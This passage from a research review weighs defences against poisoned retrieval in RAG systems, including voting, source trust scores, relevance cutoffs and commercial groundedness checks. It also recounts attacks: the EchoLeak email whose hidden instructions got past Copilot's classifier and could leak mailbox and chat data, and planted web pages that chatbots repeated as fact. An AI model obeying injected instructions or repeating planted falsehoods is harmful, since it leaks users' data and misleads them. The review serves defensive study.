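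Their test of voting is the closest of these experiments to RobustRAG's approach. In the simplest version, GPT-4o gave a verdict on each retrieved passage separately and the most common verdict won. In the second version, it gave one verdict for each of three clusters of passages. In the third, it also wrote a passage from memory, and the system chose the verdict of the most confident cluster. The attack success rates were:

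| Defence | FEVER (general claims) | HealthVer (health) | SciFact (science) | Climate-FEVER (climate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| Vote by passage | 93% | 78% | 98% | 87% |
| Vote by cluster | 54% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
| Most confident cluster, with memory | 33% | 47% | 62% | 43% |

Voting by passage made the attack more successful on every dataset. The attack's success rates without a defence match those for five planted passages among ten, so this test probably used the same setup. Each planted passage gives a clear verdict on its own, while a genuine passage on the same subject may not settle the claim. If five planted passages produce votes for "refuted", three genuine ones produce votes for "supported" and two lack enough information, the verdict is "refuted" by five votes to three. A model reading all ten together could at least weigh the evidence.

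Answering from each passage separately should help more when fewer passages are planted, because answers from two clean passages can outvote the answer from one poisoned passage. Even without a defence, a single planted passage among ten changed GPT-4o's verdict for only 21–48% of claims, depending on the dataset.

### One poisoned chunk that nothing contradicts

An uncovered question may get no honest votes. Suppose the system retrieves one chunk that names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive and four that don't mention who runs the company. The Cook chunk has no near-copy for a clustering method to find, and ReliabilityRAG's rule keeps it because it contradicts none of the other four. If the model answers from each chunk separately, "Tim Cook" gets the only vote, and the system returns that answer unless it treats the four non-answers as votes to abstain.

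Even a perfect contradiction detector would keep the chunk, because there is no contradiction to detect. Perplexity and distance methods don't need other chunks about the same fact, so they could still flag it, but only if its wording or embedding is unusual.

Wu and colleagues similarly compared the model's verdict from memory, its verdict with retrieval and the correct label. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when all three agreed that a claim was supported or refuted, and 98% of the time when all three were "not enough information". This experiment probably used five planted passages too, so a single passage might succeed less often. Still, the results suggest that poison is most effective where a grounding gate would otherwise have declined.

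A system could require two chunks to support an answer before giving it. A single planted chunk would then fail on a question that no other chunk covers, but the system would also refuse legitimate questions that only one chunk answers. The attacker could also plant a second chunk that makes the same claim in different words.

Cordon-MAS applies this idea to the grounding gate, with an answerability gate that receives only cross-checked claims. Its protection on an uncovered question depends on what counts as cross-checking. If a claim passes whenever nothing contradicts it, the lone Cook chunk passes. Requiring support from another source would block the chunk, but the system would then have to determine whether two chunks come from independent sources.

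### Checking who supplied a chunk

Provenance controls use the source of a chunk as evidence. They can distinguish two equally fluent and relevant passages if one came from the company's records office and the other from an anonymous account. The system has to verify the source when the document enters the collection, because an attacker can write anything in the text; one example passage from Wu and colleagues opens by crediting Reuters.

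Kumar and Sahaym describe one way to combine source and content. They add a factor $\kappa_s$, based on the source's record, to their cost-based rule, so that the system blocks a chunk when its estimated probability $p$ of being poisoned satisfies

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\rho\,\kappa_s},$$

where ρ is the same cost ratio as before and $\kappa_s$ starts at 1 for a new source, falls as reviewers confirm its documents as clean and rises as they confirm them as poisoned. They limit it to between 0.25 and 20. With ρ = 10, the cutoff is 9.1% for a new source, 28.6% for the most trusted and 0.5% for the least trusted. A fluent false passage that the detector rates at 5% would therefore get through from a new source but not from a distrusted one.

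This protection depends on how fast trust changes. In the researchers' simulations, a source with a long clean record became no more trusted than a new one after 19 confirmed poisonings if they assumed that 34.3% of documents were poisoned to begin with, and after three if they assumed 5%. Slow changes give an attacker who takes over a trusted account more time, but fast changes make it easier to discredit an honest source with false reports. With the 5% assumption, an honest source would become less trusted than a new one if reviewers wrongly marked just over 1.3% of its documents as poisoned.

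Kumar and Sahaym don't count any of this as evidence that provenance detects poison. In their experiments the source identifier alone separated poisoned from clean documents perfectly (AUROC 1.000) because they had assigned all the sources themselves. Real attackers may use compromised accounts, edit pages on trusted sites or create many identities, and the study didn't test the last of these. It also excluded fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources and didn't test whether the system could distinguish poison from a genuine correction. For example, a new policy document should contradict the old one, and both may come from the same office.

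## Evidence from deployed systems and products

The medical assistant in *MAM-AI* is close to a finished product. It runs offline on an Android device, searches 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents and puts the three best matches into the prompt of a small language model. Delayed funding held up the planned trial with nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, so the assistant is still a prototype, and all the evidence about it comes from benchmarks.

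Its author wanted a gate because adding retrieved passages made the model's answers slightly worse on average. If a low relevance score reliably indicated useless passages, the system could ignore them and answer from the model's memory.

The study used clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya and the 20 highest-ranked passages for each, a total of 6,228 question-passage pairs. Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model, had graded the passages for relevance from 0 to 6, and a grade of 3 or more counted as relevant. Cosine similarity separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.72. A margin rule, based on how far the top passage outscores the others, reached only 0.57, barely better than chance. The study cites a rule of thumb that a score needs an AUROC of about 0.80 for a single cutoff to be worth using.

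The next table uses a stricter standard, a grade of 5 or more, which about 20% of the passages met.

| Cosine cutoff | Passages kept | Kept passages that meet the standard (precision) | Good passages kept (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41% | 24% |

Even the strictest cutoff, which discarded three quarters of the good passages, kept more bad passages than good ones. To lose no more than a tenth of the good passages, an operator has to set the cutoff at 0.50, which on these figures also lets in about 65% of the bad ones. So the relevance score is a weak gate even when nobody is attacking the system.

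The study indicates that an operator would have to set the threshold low. At 0.50, a planted passage would only have to match the question about as well as most of the top 20 passages already do. The study did not test poisoned text, so it gives no miss rate for planted passages.

One case comes close to an accidental version of the problem. For a question about treating severe vomiting in pregnancy, the retriever returned a study exercise in which students had to find out the treatment. The exercise contained no clinical information but ranked above the passage on managing the condition, presumably because it was on the right subject.

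The author also tested whether the score could predict when retrieval would improve an answer. On 300 questions with a different small model, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The author concludes that a usable signal would have to come from the answering model, such as its confidence in the answer. Confidence might help with ordinary retrieval failures, but Ren and colleagues found that poisoned context made a model more confident.

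This collection's main protection against poisoned text is that outsiders can't add to it. The author chose the documents and distributes them as a fixed bundle, with a checksum for each source file. The checksums would reveal any later change to a file, but not a false statement that was there from the start.

### What commercial grounding checks measure

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell groundedness checks to companies that build RAG systems. Each check compares a finished answer with source text that the customer supplies.

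| Service | Result | What the customer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | A grounding score and a relevance score | A minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99 |
| Microsoft Azure | Grounded or ungrounded | The subject area, the task, and whether to include explanations |
| Google Cloud | A support score from 0 to 1, with citations | A citation threshold, 0.6 by default |

According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Amazon's relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question and does not rate the retrieved chunks. In Amazon's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. If the customer sets the minimum grounding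 and relevance scores to 0.7, the service blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either.

If a planted source gave Osaka as Japan's capital, raising Bedrock's minimum scores would not block the answer "Osaka". A strict minimum would also tend to block the correct answer, "Tokyo", from a model that ignored the planted source, because Bedrock treats any information in an answer that is not in the source as ungrounded.

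Azure has an optional feature, still in preview, that rewrites ungrounded answers to match the source. In one example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the answer gives a patient's name as Kevin, the source gives it as Jane, and the service changes the answer to Jane. If the only source were a planted chunk naming Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive, and the model answered "Sam Altman" from memory, the same feature would presumably replace the right answer with the attacker's.

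Microsoft tells customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date, which leaves customers to deal with false sources. The Decoder reported that when Microsoft announced the rewriting feature, the company said the feature improves agreement with the source documents but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a support score that is roughly the share of an answer's claims supported by the supplied passages, which Google calls "facts". Each sentence counts as one claim. An answer about the film *Titanic* that names the right director in one sentence and a wrong co-star in the next scores 0.54.

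Google Cloud also lets customers label each passage with its author, which helps to check attributions. For example, if a passage labelled "Wikipedia" gives Toronto as the capital of Ontario, it supports that claim better when the claim is attributed to Wikipedia than when it is attributed to the Ontario government. However, Google Cloud describes no way to give a passage more weight because its author is more reliable.

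None of the three companies claims that its grounding check detects false or malicious sources. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists a separate feature for detecting injected instructions, Prompt Shields, alongside groundedness detection. Amazon Bedrock also has a prompt-attack filter, but neither that filter nor Bedrock's other content filters check text that the customer has marked as a grounding source, unless the customer also marks it as content to guard. A Bedrock customer could therefore turn on both the grounding check and the prompt-attack filter and still leave retrieved passages unscreened for injected instructions.

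### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's emails, files and chats. According to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the security company Aim Security reported a flaw in it, later called EchoLeak, in January 2025. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Microsoft published the vulnerability in June. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 in its record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

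SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes an attack that Aim Security demonstrated using an email from an outsider. When the user asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email and followed instructions in it that could have sent the attacker private data, including data from the user's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats. The user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and the vulnerability record from GCVE (2025) also lists exploitation as "none".

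Copilot had a classifier for injected instructions, but the email got past it. SC Media mentions no relevance threshold or groundedness check, so it is unclear whether Copilot had either. A relevance threshold would probably have let the email through, because the email was relevant to the user's question. A groundedness check is meant to detect unsupported answers, but the harm here was a leak.

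Ensar Seker, a security specialist at SOCRadar quoted by SC Media, recommended that organisations stop such tools from reading external email. This controls the source of a chunk, so it would work however relevant the email was. EchoLeak shows that an outsider's text can reach the context of a major product, but it was a prompt injection, so it does not show whether Copilot would have repeated a false fact.

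### Planted pages on the open web

For *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely presented him as a champion hot-dog eater. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. The page had almost no competition, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line.

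Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes a larger test that researchers at Fudan University ran in spring 2026. On nine public sites, they posted articles about three topics: a fictional concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a fictional keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. They asked ten AI search tools the same five questions about each topic every day for a week.

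Eight of the ten tools cited the posts about the fictional concept. The table covers the four tools that search mainly the English-language web.

| Tool | Answers linking to a planted post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 (94%) | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 (45%) | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10% |

The researchers counted each tool's answers only from the day it first cited a post, which makes some of the rates look higher than they were over the whole week. At five questions a day, ChatGPT's 20 answers cover only four days. If it answered all 35 questions that week, its rate for the week was 20%. The researchers also don't specify which Google product they tested.

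Before posting anything, they checked that none of the tools could give an informative answer about the fictional concept or the keyboard. The test is therefore the closest on record to a live attack on a question that existing sources don't cover. The planted text didn't always shape the answer, though. Perplexity linked to the posts in more than a third of its answers without repeating any of the planted details, and an answer can link to a post while casting doubt on its claims.

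The other two topics produced much less. Of the four English-web tools, only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 4 of 35 answers, and none cited the posts about the keyboard. The programmer result is unsurprising, because those posts competed with a lot of existing discussion. The keyboard result is harder to explain, because the keyboard, like the Cactus Gravity Protocol, was fictional. Questions about it may have retrieved pages about real keyboards, but the researchers changed the subject, the competition and the type of question at once, so their results can't separate these causes.

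In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, the ten tools produced at least one citation or planted detail for nine of the topics. So the first concept doesn't seem to have been a lucky choice.

Poisoned text can succeed even when a subject is heavily covered, because few honest pages may address the specific question. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products, of which there are many. DuckDuckGo's AI summary once reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story that AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) traces to a Reddit group devoted to feeding AI systems false information. News about the president is plentiful, but few honest pages would have had reason to discuss him and rabies together.

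Some well-known cases may not involve retrieval. Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it* quotes *Nature* on a team in Gothenburg that invented a condition, bixonimania, and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server in early 2024. By that April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine. The chatbots could have retrieved the studies or learned about them in training, and a grounding gate would matter only if they retrieved them.

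None of these reports states whether the product had a grounding gate. After AI Overviews recommended glue on pizza in 2024, a Google spokesperson told Roytburg (2024) that the company was refining "when and how" it showed the overviews. A rule about when to show an answer is a gate in the broad sense, but the spokesperson didn't describe what the rule measured. After Germain's experiment, Google added an explicit mention of manipulating AI answers to its spam policy. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google says the change only clarifies existing rules. The policy applies to the publisher's conduct, so it can cover a page that is perfectly relevant to the question.

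India TV News reported that by June 2026 researchers had noticed chatbots adding warnings, flagging answers as low-confidence and skipping some questionable sites. These behaviours could come from a grounding gate, a source filter or a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on their defences.

### What outsiders can observe

These cases show that planted text reaches products that millions of people use, and that the products sometimes repeat it. We can infer little from them about how often this happens, because most are known only through the admission of the people who planted the text or the absurdity of the claim. A plausible false claim about a small company might never attract attention. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he began with a tip that people were apparently already manipulating AI answers this way,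 but nobody has published a count.

Failed attempts rarely become news, so the unsuccessful keyboard posts are unusually informative. Across all three topics in the Fudan test, 176 of 1,004 answers (18%) linked to a planted post. But the researchers wrote the questions to match their posts, so the figure doesn't measure the rate for ordinary users.

Exposure to sites where the public can write is easier to measure than poisoning itself. The Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna reports in *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* that Cornell researchers found text from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia in answers to about half of the queries they studied, and that it made up nearly a quarter of the citations. These figures don't show how much of that text was poisoned.

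An outsider also can't see relevance scores, thresholds or the passages that a system retrieved but dropped. When the English-web tools didn't use the keyboard posts, their search may have missed the posts, a gate may have rejected them, or the model may have received them in its prompt and left them out of its answer. Only a rejection by the gate would count in favour of gating. The operators could check their logs to see which happened, but none of the companies in these cases has published the figures.
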